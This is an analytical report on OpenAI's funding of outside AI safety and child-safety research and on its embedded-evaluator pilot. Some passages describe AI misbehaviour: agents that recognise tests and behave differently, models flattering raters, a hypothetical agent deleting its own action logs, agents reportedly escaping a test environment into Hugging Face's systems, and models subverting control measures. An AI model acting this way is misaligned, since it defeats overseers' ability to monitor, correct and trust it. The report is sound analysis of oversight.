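Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how to design rules when people have different information and interests. In an auction, the standard example, the seller doesn't know what each bidder would pay, but well-chosen rules can give bidders a reason to reveal it. With their colleagues, they want to apply similar methods to AI systems, whose aims a developer may not know either.

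Part of their project studies how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. Another part concerns memory, which developers can control in an AI system but employers can't control in workers. For example, a developer may test whether an agent will steal money when it detects no monitoring. An agent that remembers 50 earlier tests may recognise the next one and not steal. Erasing its memory after each test prevents it from comparing them, which makes its behaviour more informative. But this also erases useful information, such as a user's correction of an earlier mistake.

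The approach assumes that an AI system responds to incentives fairly consistently. Current models often don't, so the theory may fit future systems better than the ones researchers can test it on now.

#### Predicting where training will end

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Many settings of the parameters can fit the training data about equally well, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. This matters for alignment because some of those settings may make a model behave badly in new situations. For example, a model trained to give answers that people rate as honest could learn either to be honest or to say what its raters already believe, and its answers would look the same in both cases wherever the raters are right.

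Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent. Standard optimisers behave roughly like a ball rolling downhill with friction, which stops in whichever valley it reaches. Energy Conserving Descent removes the friction, so the ball keeps moving. They designed it so that the places the ball visits follow a known probability distribution. The Stanford team will test the optimiser on larger models and try to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones.

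Even if this works, a formula for how often training ends in each kind of solution is useful only if researchers can tell which solutions are aligned, for example by telling an honest model from one that flatters its raters. The weak-to-strong experiments had the same problem.

At least two other grants went to Stanford. According to the university's department of management science and engineering, Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi will lead a study of what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

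The institute recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, so those that started around the February 2026 announcement would end between about August 2026 and February 2028. Many final reports are not yet due. The reports go to the Alignment Project's team, which did not promise applicants that it would publish them.

### The second round that did not open

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it wrote that applications for the next round would open that summer. By August, it was saying on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

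The institute gave no reason there, but lack of money is a plausible one. It wrote on the same page that it had awarded more than £27 million in the first round, the full amount it had announced in February. A second round would have needed new contributions. OpenAI had promised money only for the first round, so it did not break a promise when the second did not open. It hasn't announced a further contribution.

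### Testing OpenAI's claim that it has no influence

OpenAI wrote that its money does not "create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process", and the timing supports this. The institute opened the programme and set its priorities in July 2025, and planned to choose the winners by 19 November, three months before OpenAI announced its contribution. OpenAI and the institute must have talked before the announcement, and the decisions may have run late, but most of the reviewing had probably finished before OpenAI had much chance to affect it.

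The institute's rules allowed each funder in the coalition to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". The institute wrote this before OpenAI joined, and there is no evidence that OpenAI used the option. But under this rule, a funder could have a say in judging applications even as one donor among many.

Donors could also choose which projects their money went to. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, contributed up to $1 million specifically for research in Canada, and Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that four Canadian researchers received their awards through CIFAR's own programme. Restricting money to one country is harmless, but it would be more concerning if a developer could fund only the approved projects it liked. OpenAI's statement seems to rule this out, but neither OpenAI nor the UK's AI Security Institute said in their February announcements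 which projects OpenAI's money supports. Publishing a list of those projects would easily settle the matter.

#### The advisers

OpenAI is also connected to the project through Zico Kolter, one of the project's expert advisers, who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and later became chair of its Safety and Security Committee. The UK AI Security Institute describes him only as a professor and head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

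How much this matters depends on what the advisers do. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported that the advisory board leads the project, which would give Kolter considerable power over it. The institute describes a more limited role, in which the advisers "guide the direction and research focus" and a separate Selection Board makes the funding decisions on the advice of the assessment panel. The institute's guidance for applicants doesn't name the members of the board or the panel, so outsiders can't check whether any adviser also sits on either.

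Kolter is therefore most likely to influence which subjects the project considers important. He is one of at least seven advisers, including Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Kolter is also an obvious choice, since he is a leading expert on attacks against language models. The sensible remedy is for the institute to disclose his position at OpenAI next to his university post, which would do it no harm.

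Bengio has a more direct possible conflict of interest, although it doesn't involve OpenAI. He advises the Alignment Project, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, is one of its grantees. The institute told applicants that it would take conflicts of interest into account from the first stage of assessment, so he may have had no part in the decision to fund LawZero. The institute did not mention his advisory role when it presented LawZero's project as an example of its work.

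The institute has reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. It advertises its "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, and its staff include senior former employees of OpenAI. OpenAI's grant pays for outside researchers and not for the institute's own work, which limits the conflict of interest. But OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money, and if the institute wants another round, it will need donors of that size to give again.

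The Alignment Project is arguably more independent of OpenAI than the AI Safety Fund, because a government body runs it and OpenAI was a late contributor. The AI Safety Fund also had an outside administrator at first, but since 2025 OpenAI and the other developers have overseen the organisation that manages it.

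## Grants for research on mental health and children

From late 2025, OpenAI also offered money for research on how AI chatbots, including its own, might harm their users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. A month later the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. By May 2026, multiple families had sued AI companies over their children's suicides (Duffy 2026, *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools*, CNN).

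OpenAI didn't mention the lawsuits when it announced the grants, so only the timing connects them. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it promised about $9.5 million through four programmes, nearly as much as through the Superalignment Fast Grants. Some of the money was for services rather than research.

### Mental health

OpenAI accepted applications for its mental health grants from 1 to 19 December 2025. In *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), it announced that it would award up to $2 million to outside researchers, and that a panel of its own researchers and experts would choose the recipients by 15 January 2026. On the application page, OpenAI (2025) set each award at $5,000 to $100,000 and did not repeat the Fast Grants' 10% cap on indirect costs.

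OpenAI suggested questions such as these:

- How do people express distress or delusions in different languages and cultures, and do AI systems recognise it?
- Do existing safeguards still work when people use slang or dialect?
- How should a chatbot change its tone for a teenager, or for someone who is grieving?
- How do models respond to images connected with eating disorders?
- What do people who have experienced mental illness find supportive or harmful in a chatbot?

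Research on slang could help developers spot users who may be in danger. Companies do this with classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories. A classifier trained on plain statements about suicide may miss a teenager who writes "unalive" instead. Researchers could collect such phrases, ask clinicians to label them, and count how many the classifier misses. If it catches 95 of 100 plain statements but only 60 of 100 in slang, the developer can add more slang to the training data.

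OpenAI's list of suggested topics did not include measuring how often chatbots make depression or delusions worse. The topics were only examples, so applicants could still propose this, but a good study would probably need records of real conversations, which OpenAI didn't offer.

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had received more than 1,000 entries and had notified the winners. It did not name them or say how many there were. If it spent the full $2 million, it made at least 20 awards. OpenAI had asked for papers, datasets and similar outputs but set no public deadline for them. The money came from the company, OpenAI Group PBC, so the recipients can't be identified from the nonprofit's tax returns.

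### Teenagers' development

OpenAI's largest programme of this kind opened on 8 September 2026. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million for research on people aged 13 to 17, with a focus on their social and emotional development. A single project could receive up to $1 million. Applications closed on 6 October, and a panel of "internal experts and advisors" was to notify the winners by 13 November.

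This time OpenAI invited research on whether AI helps or harms its users. In such research, it is hard to tell cause from effect. Suppose 30% of teenagers who talk to a chatbot every day are lonely, compared with 15% of the rest. The chatbot may have made some of them lonely, or lonely teenagers may be more likely to talk to chatbots. Researchers could follow the same teenagers for several years to see whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. They could also ask a randomly chosen half of a group to stop using chatbots for a month, which is much faster but can only detect short-term effects.

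OpenAI allowed either approach, but its timetable seems to suit the faster one better. OpenAI requires a progress update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings "where appropriate", and may prefer projects that can inform policy in the near or medium term. A study of teenagers that started in November could easily still be recruiting participants when the update is due.

Applicants who wanted to study minors had to explain how they would obtain consent, protect private data and respond if a participant disclosed harm. For example, researchers need to decide in advance whom to contact if a 14-year-old tells an interviewer that she is hurting herself. OpenAI also restored the 10% limit on overheads, this time as a share of the whole grant.

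### Youth organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa

The smallest programme mixed research with practical help for young people. OpenAI's *EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant* (2026), announced on 28 January, offered €500,000 to charities and research organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, generally in awards of €25,000 to €100,000. OpenAI later named 12 recipients in OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and wellbeing in EMEA*, with a one-line description of each project. Five of the projects are mainly research or evaluation:

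| Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|
| Centre for Information Policy Leadership | Using AI to estimate people's ages |
| East Europe Foundation, Ukraine | How teenagers in countries affected by conflict use AI for learning and mental health support |
| Mental Health Innovations, UK | How well chatbots direct people to crisis services |
| OPEN, France | The effects of AI on young people |
| Open Source Association, Jordan | AI-assisted reporting systems for survivors of trafficking and gender-based violence |

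The other seven mainly provide services. e-Enfance in France, FSM in Germany, Parent Zone in the UK, Teen Turn in Ireland and UNICRI, a United Nations research institute, teach young people, parents or teachers about AI or digital life. Parent Zone will also pass on lessons for policy and product design. Luma in Kenya is building an AI tutor for remote communities, and Telefono Azzurro in Italy runs an AI-based mental health platform for teenagers.

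Only the Ukrainian and French research projects are clearly about how young people use AI or how it affects them. OpenAI did not publish the individual amounts, but the average grant would be about €42,000, so such research probably received well under half of the €500,000.

### The children's research network

In November 2026, OpenAI promised a further $2 million, this time to a research network connected with the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI. France, Spain and Kenya had launched the coalition that July at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. allAfrica's *New Coalition Puts Children's Rights At the Centre of the AI Age* lists 17 countries, the European Commission and several UN bodies among its first members. The coalition is separate from the Beneficial AI for Children coalition, which OpenAI helped to found and the Paris Peace Forum (2025) announced in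 February 2025.

France, Spain, Kenya and Australia now chair the newer coalition, according to El Balad's *إطلاق خارطة طريق لتحالف حقوق الطفل وحمايته في عصر الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), which draws on a statement from the French presidency. The coalition planned a worldwide network of public, academic and private research centres, and asked companies to fund independent research and open their models to independent evaluation.

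The French presidency published the accompanying charter, *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (Élysée, 2026), on 10 November, during the Paris Peace Forum. AFP's *IA générative : une charte pour protéger les plus jeunes* (2026) describes it as non-binding and names OpenAI and Anthropic among its supporters. The signatories pledge to build in a high level of safety and privacy by default, adapt AI products to children's stages of development, and set up a programme of independent research.

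Two days later, OpenAI wrote in *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* that research teams would keep control of their conclusions and that findings would be published, "including negative or inconclusive results". A negative result usually means that a study found no effect, which would be good news for OpenAI in a study of harm. But the promise covers all findings, so it should also apply to a study that finds serious harm.

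ABC Color's *Más de 50 países se comprometen a situar derechos de infancia* (2026) reports that €8 million in funding was announced for the research initiative. If that includes OpenAI's $2 million, OpenAI is paying a little over a fifth. OpenAI did not say who would administer the money or choose the researchers. It also gave no timetable and did not say how the money would be divided, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) noted.

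OpenAI's contribution is for tools to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children. The coalition eventually wants AI systems meant to benefit children to need authorisation before they go on sale, which would require shared evaluation methods. OpenAI may therefore be helping to pay for a test that its own products will have to pass. If that test consisted only of single questions about suicide, it would be cheap to run but would miss a chatbot that answers them well and still encourages a lonely child to depend on it over several months.

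### Should a company pay for research into its own product's harms?

If the research finds serious harm, OpenAI could lose users and lawsuits and face stricter regulation. The children's rights organisation 5Rights Foundation (2026) argues that commercial incentives too often come before children's best interests in AI. It was writing about AI products in general, but a company has much the same incentives when it decides which studies to fund.

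A funder can distort the evidence without interfering in any individual study, by choosing safer questions or researchers who already think the product is harmless. Unfavourable results may also stay private. Suppose 20 teams study a chatbot, and ten find harm while ten find none. If half of the teams that find harm don't publish, only five of the 15 published studies will report harm, even if all 15 are honest.

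The four programmes differ considerably in how well they guard against this:

| Programme | Who chooses the researchers | Who controls the conclusions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | OpenAI's own panel | Not stated | Not stated, though papers are among the suggested outputs |
| Teen development | OpenAI's internal experts and advisers | Not stated | Encouraged but not required |
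| Europe, Middle East and Africa | A council, with legal and communications sign-off | Not stated | Applicants must be willing to share their findings |
| Children's research network | Not stated by OpenAI | The research teams | Promised, including negative and inconclusive results |

The children's network has the best safeguards on paper, but they come from a non-binding charter, and much depends on who selects the teams. In OpenAI's teen programme, applicants must disclose conflicts of interest, and reviewers consider whether a project's findings would be trustworthy, regardless of whether those findings favour AI companies. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether applicants meet them. Reviewers also consider how well a project complements OpenAI's internal research agenda, which gives the company another way to steer the programme.

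OpenAI may prefer studies of teenagers that involve ChatGPT. This increases its conflict of interest but also makes the research more useful, since a grant programme that avoided its funder's product would be easy to dismiss as public relations.

The teen programme's greatest weakness is that grantees must send OpenAI a final report but don't have to publish anything. The company could therefore learn of a serious harm that parents and regulators never hear about. The Fast Grants were better because OpenAI expected grantees to make their results public. OpenAI could require a short public summary from the teen programme's grantees, even though there are good reasons to keep some data about teenagers private and journals can take a long time to publish a paper.

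OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve any award in the European programme. That could be a routine check before a press release, but it also lets people whose job is to protect the company's reputation reject an awkward project. OpenAI expected the results to feed into its "product, policy and regulatory engagements", and it announced the recipients in the same post as its recommendations to European policymakers. The grants may well do some good, but they also help OpenAI's lobbying.

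The best argument for the grants is that there may be less research without them, since someone has to pay for it and the companies have the money. Outside researchers are also freer to publish bad news than OpenAI's own staff, even when OpenAI pays them. If an OpenAI-funded team found harm, the result would be especially credible because OpenAI had no reason to want it. A finding that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers would deserve more caution until researchers without OpenAI funding had replicated it.

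More distance between funders and researchers would also help. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to test AI products and publish guides for parents. Duffy reports that the institute's budget of $20 million a year comes from the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, Pinterest and several philanthropists, and that, according to Common Sense, the funders will have no say in its operation or research. The donors can still stop giving, as with the pooled funds for AI safety.

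A French government commission has proposed measures that depend less on companies' goodwill. According to Vidal's *IA générative : des experts pointent le risque de dépendance et d'affaiblissement cognitif*, the commission's report recommends independent evaluations before and after an AI system goes on sale, and access to data for authorities and accredited researchers. Such access could help someone studying whether chatbots worsen depression more than a grant would, because a public funder can pay a researcher's salary but only OpenAI can supply ChatGPT's usage records. OpenAI did not offer this access when it announced the four programmes.

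## The 2026 Safety Fellowship and the OpenAI Foundation's safety money

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship pays outside researchers to work on AI safety for just under five months but gives them no access to the company's internal systems. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a separate pilot that gives four outside organisations some access to those systems and pays two of them. The OpenAI Foundation has the largest sums and plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, though only part of that is for safety.

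### The Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced the fellowship on 6 April, hours after The New Yorker published a critical investigation of the company. The pilot programme runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and is open to researchers, engineers and practitioners outside OpenAI. Fellows get a monthly stipend, support with computing costs and mentoring from OpenAI staff. They can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley. *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes Constellation as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. OpenAI expects each fellow to finish with a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

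OpenAI listed these priority areas, among others:

- safety evaluation, ethics and robustness;
- scalable mitigations, presumably safeguards that still work when millions of people use a model;
- privacy-preserving safety methods, which might include ways to detect misuse without staff reading people's conversations;
- agentic oversight, or keeping watch over AI agents;
- high-severity misuse, such as help with building weapons.

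Weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability, two of OpenAI's three main interests in 2023, are not on the 2026 list. Applicants could still propose them, and agentic oversight overlaps with the third, scalable oversight. But in 2023 OpenAI mainly wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, while most of the 2026 topics are already practical problems with the models it sells.

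The terms also differ from those of the 2023 Superalignment Fellowship:

| | Superalignment Fellowship (2023) | Safety Fellowship (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Open to | Graduate students | Researchers, engineers and practitioners from a range of fields |
| Length | One year, with hopes of continuing the programme | Just under 21 weeks |
| Stipend | $75,000 | Monthly, with details in the application form |
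| Research costs | $75,000 for compute and research | Compute support and API credits |
| Contact with OpenAI | Slack workspace and office hours | Mentors who work closely with fellows |
| Expected results | Published or otherwise public results | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar by the end |
| Answer to applicants | Within four weeks of the deadline | Within twelve weeks of the deadline |

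The 2023 fellowship gave researchers more freedom than the 2026 one. Students could have spent their research money on any company's models or on renting computers. The fellowship also lasted a year, which is long enough to abandon a bad idea and start again. In the 21 weeks of the 2026 fellowship, a fellow can build a benchmark or run a well-planned set of experiments, but has little time to follow up a surprising result. The 2023 stipend works out at $6,250 a month, and at that rate a 2026 fellow would earn about $30,000.

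The newer programme is better for people outside universities, and it promises closer contact with OpenAI's researchers. As with the Fast Grants, that contact depends on particular people staying at the company. By early October, less than a month after the fellowship began, OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety, though they may not have been mentors.

Constellation may give the programme some stability. OpenAI told applicants to send questions to an address at Constellation, so the nonprofit evidently helps run the programme. It could keep the office and the group of fellows going if OpenAI reorganises again, but it could not replace the mentors' knowledge of OpenAI's models.

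The Next Web objected that the fellowship has outsiders study safety from a distance when OpenAI could be rebuilding the safety teams it dissolved. Fellows can find and publish weaknesses, while safety employees can examine a model during training and argue for delaying its release. A short pilot for outsiders can't make up for losing those employees, but OpenAI could pay for both the fellowship and new safety teams.

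#### What API credits can't buy

The fellows' API credits are enough for many useful studies, such as testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests or whether an agent resists prompt injection.

Finding out why a model behaves as it does is much harder. Suppose a fellow finds that an agent deletes a log of its own actions in 3% of tests. Through the API, she can vary the task and see whether the rate changes, but she can't check whether training rewarded similar behaviour or whether an earlier version of the model deleted the log less often. She could study an open model instead, as Constantin Venhoff did at Oxford, but her findings might not apply to OpenAI's models.

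Outsiders with API credits also can't see what happens inside OpenAI before a release. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A researcher needs OpenAI's internal records to investigate an incident like that.

### The embedded evaluators

Sam Altman pledged that kind of access on 12 September 2026, saying independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman was responding to a similar pledge from Anthropic.

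Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper from 21 September, argues that evaluators need to work inside a company because some risks depend on how it uses its models internally. The paper recommends that they examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions it applies to them, and how well its models are aligned. It also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

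OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports which of them OpenAI is paying.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them aligned and under control, and whether anyone could detect it | Yes |
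| Goodfire | Models' internal computations during training | Yes |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring systems | No |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No |

#### What the assessors can do

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed of the four projects. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert their controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened while OpenAI's staff were using the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

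If Apollo's six people work full time, they will have about 500 working days, far more than outsiders had a few months earlier. Three researchers, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days on site investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material and so little time that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong or missing key details.

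METR will get checkpoints from the training run, which are versions of the model that OpenAI saved along the way, and records of what the model did. If the finished model deletes logs, METR could test the checkpoints to find roughly when the behaviour began, then look at what the model was doing in training at that point, which the fellow with API credits could not do. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment is narrower than METR had proposed, and the two have yet to agree on the scope of the second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

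Goodfire's work looks more like consultancy. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to debug and improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If that is right, Goodfire has at least shown that it values its independence, but it is still awkward for an independent assessor to have a possible buyer as a client.

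Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce's staff will see several of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception, along with many transcripts and the models' raw chains of thought. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this with a fuller assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also look at how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

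#### What OpenAI still controls

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI has to approve each member of the embedded team, and can reasonably screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access the team asks for.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She argued that employees help investigators find their blind spots. Even assessors who can ask for any document need to know it exists, and outsiders would often learn of it from a conversation between colleagues.

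Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, Apollo could publish this if it found it in the logs. If it didn't, and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

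OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can ask both Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports. It agreed not to withhold anything from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to check, since embarrassing information about an unreleased model is usually also confidential.

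Transluce faces a stricter restriction in one respect, because it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. If it found a serious problem in one of them, it would tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but it couldn't tell the public.

Both organisations can describe the conditions they worked under, and Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. This makes it harder for OpenAI to present a restricted assessment as a thorough one. Readers can give less weight to a report that calls the tests adequate but lists ten refused requests.

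#### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

The pilot falls short of "employee-like access". OpenAI's employees can read Slack, and they don't normally have to limit their conversations to a list of approved colleagues. The projects also cover less than GovAI recommended. They last for fixed periods, and none focuses mainly on the security controls and permissions of OpenAI's internal agents, even though agents escaping from a test environment caused so much alarm in July. thezvi adds that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

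All three fired employees see the pilot as a retreat. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to NPR. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left, and that nobody could explain to him why they had to after Altman's public commitment.

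The former employees are in a dispute with OpenAI, which may affect how they interpret its motives. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, made similar criticisms. But the most important facts come from the assessors' own descriptions of their agreements, so they don't depend on either source.

According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired the employees for some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make other employees more cautious about talking to the assessors.

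OpenAI mostly replied that the arrangement is new. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that embedded evaluations had no established standards and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That seems accurate for METR's checkpoints, which few outsiders have seen, but Altman's claim was different.

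ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the pilot to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 accord in which the company agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The pilot may well satisfy the accord. thezvi noticed that OpenAI's post mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge, and fears that the company has replaced a stronger commitment with a weaker one.

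#### Why the pilot isn't a grant

None of this money should be counted among OpenAI's research grants. Apollo and Goodfire are selling OpenAI a service, on questions they agreed with the company, whereas a grant would let researchers pursue their own questions even if the answers weren't useful to OpenAI. METR and Transluce accept no payment, although OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

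Apollo also has a grant for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents from the AI Safety Fund, a pooled fund to which OpenAI contributed. The subject is very close to that of Apollo's paid examination of OpenAI's own models, so someone adding up support for "research on scheming" could easily count both, though only the grant is for outside research.

### The Foundation's billion dollars

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than any of these programmes needs. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that Taylor, who chairs the Foundation, announced on 24 March that it would invest at least $1 billion during the year. That would be more than 130 times the roughly $7.6 million the nonprofit gave away in 2024, but less than 1% of its stake in OpenAI, then worth around $130 billion.

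The money is for life sciences, AI resilience, the effects of AI on jobs and the economy, and community programmes. Observer reported a single total for all of these, with details of individual programmes to follow, so the share for AI resilience can't be worked out from it. Even a small share could change the field, since one percent of $1 billion would pay for the entire Fast Grants programme again.

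In October 2025 the Foundation had already pledged a larger sum, $25 billion, for health and AI resilience. At $1 billion a year, it would need 25 years to spend that much, even if it spent nothing on jobs or communities. It could spend faster, but its wealth depends heavily on the value of its shares in OpenAI.

#### What counts as AI resilience

Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder of OpenAI, leads the AI resilience programme. He knows the technology well, but he has spent much of his career at the company whose models the programme is supposed to make safer. For its health work, the Foundation chose Jacob Trefethen, a professional grantmaker and former managing director at the funder Coefficient Giving. A safety programme arguably needs someone from outside OpenAI more than a health programme does, because safety grantees may want to study the company's failures.

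The programme aims to improve the safety of AI models, make AI tools safer for young people, and prepare for biological threats. These threats include natural diseases as well as those that people create with AI. A project to detect new flu strains in waste water could therefore qualify, although it would not be research into AI safety. So if the Foundation published a budget for AI resilience, the figure would overstate its spending on AI safety research, possibly by a lot.

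The OpenAI Foundation describes the programme's purpose even more broadly, as "practical technical solutions for maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks". Theoretical work might not fit that description, and the Alignment Project would probably suit theorists better.

### Why the People-First AI Fund doesn't count

The Foundation's best-documented grants are for purposes other than safety. Its second People-First AI Fund, announced on 1 October 2026, will give 163 nonprofits a total of $50 million, or about $307,000 each on average.

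The fund helps nonprofits explore how to use AI. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance in California is trying out AI tools to take on new clients and provide material in several languages. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable. Honolulu Civil Beat, a newsroom, uses AI to help people search records of the Hawaii legislature.

These may all be good causes, and some grantees will learn things about AI's effects that a laboratory wouldn't. A legal aid office might notice, for instance, that a chatbot gives tenants wrong advice about eviction, but nobody has asked it to test the chatbot systematically or publish the error rate. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any AI products or none. Counting these grants as safety research would make the Foundation look like one of the field's biggest funders, even though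 recipients may spend the money on office administration.

### What the Foundation has paid for safety research

The nonprofit seems to have paid little, if any, of the missing half of the Fast Grants in 2025. Its tax return for that year shows only about $41 million in grants altogether, according to the New York Times, and Observer reports that $40.5 million went to 208 nonprofits through the first People-First AI Fund.

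That leaves roughly $500,000 for everything else, or perhaps $1 million if the Times rounded down. The nonprofit therefore almost certainly didn't pay the other $5 million in 2025, unless it recorded much of the People-First grants in a different year. The company or Eric Schmidt may have paid it instead, or it may not have been paid at all. The money left would have covered the third instalment that the Center for AI Safety was probably due.

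This table separates what OpenAI's nonprofit promised from what it is known to have awarded or paid. The 2026 plan and the $25 billion pledge probably overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

| Commitment | Promised | Awarded or paid | For safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | $10 million, with Schmidt and possibly the company | $4.9 million paid in 2024 | Yes |
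| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | A share of more than $10 million | $1 million paid in 2024 | Yes |
| First People-First AI Fund, 2025 | $50 million | $40.5 million granted in 2025 | No |
| Health and AI resilience, October 2025 | $25 billion | At most about $1 million by the end of 2025 | Partly |
| Plan for 2026 | At least $1 billion | Includes support for the Youth AI Safety Institute, if the Foundation counts it under the plan | Partly |
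| Second People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | 163 recipients chosen | No |

OpenAI's staff chose the winners of the Fast Grants, while the Foundation is only one of several donors to the Youth AI Safety Institute. Supporting the institute fits Zaremba's aim of making AI safer for young people. The Foundation's money there funds independent tests of AI products, but not alignment research.

If the Foundation also paid OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project, that payment was larger than all the safety-related grants the nonprofit made in 2024 combined. The Foundation's 2026 tax return should show whether it made that contribution and how much of the $1 billion it had paid by the end of the year.
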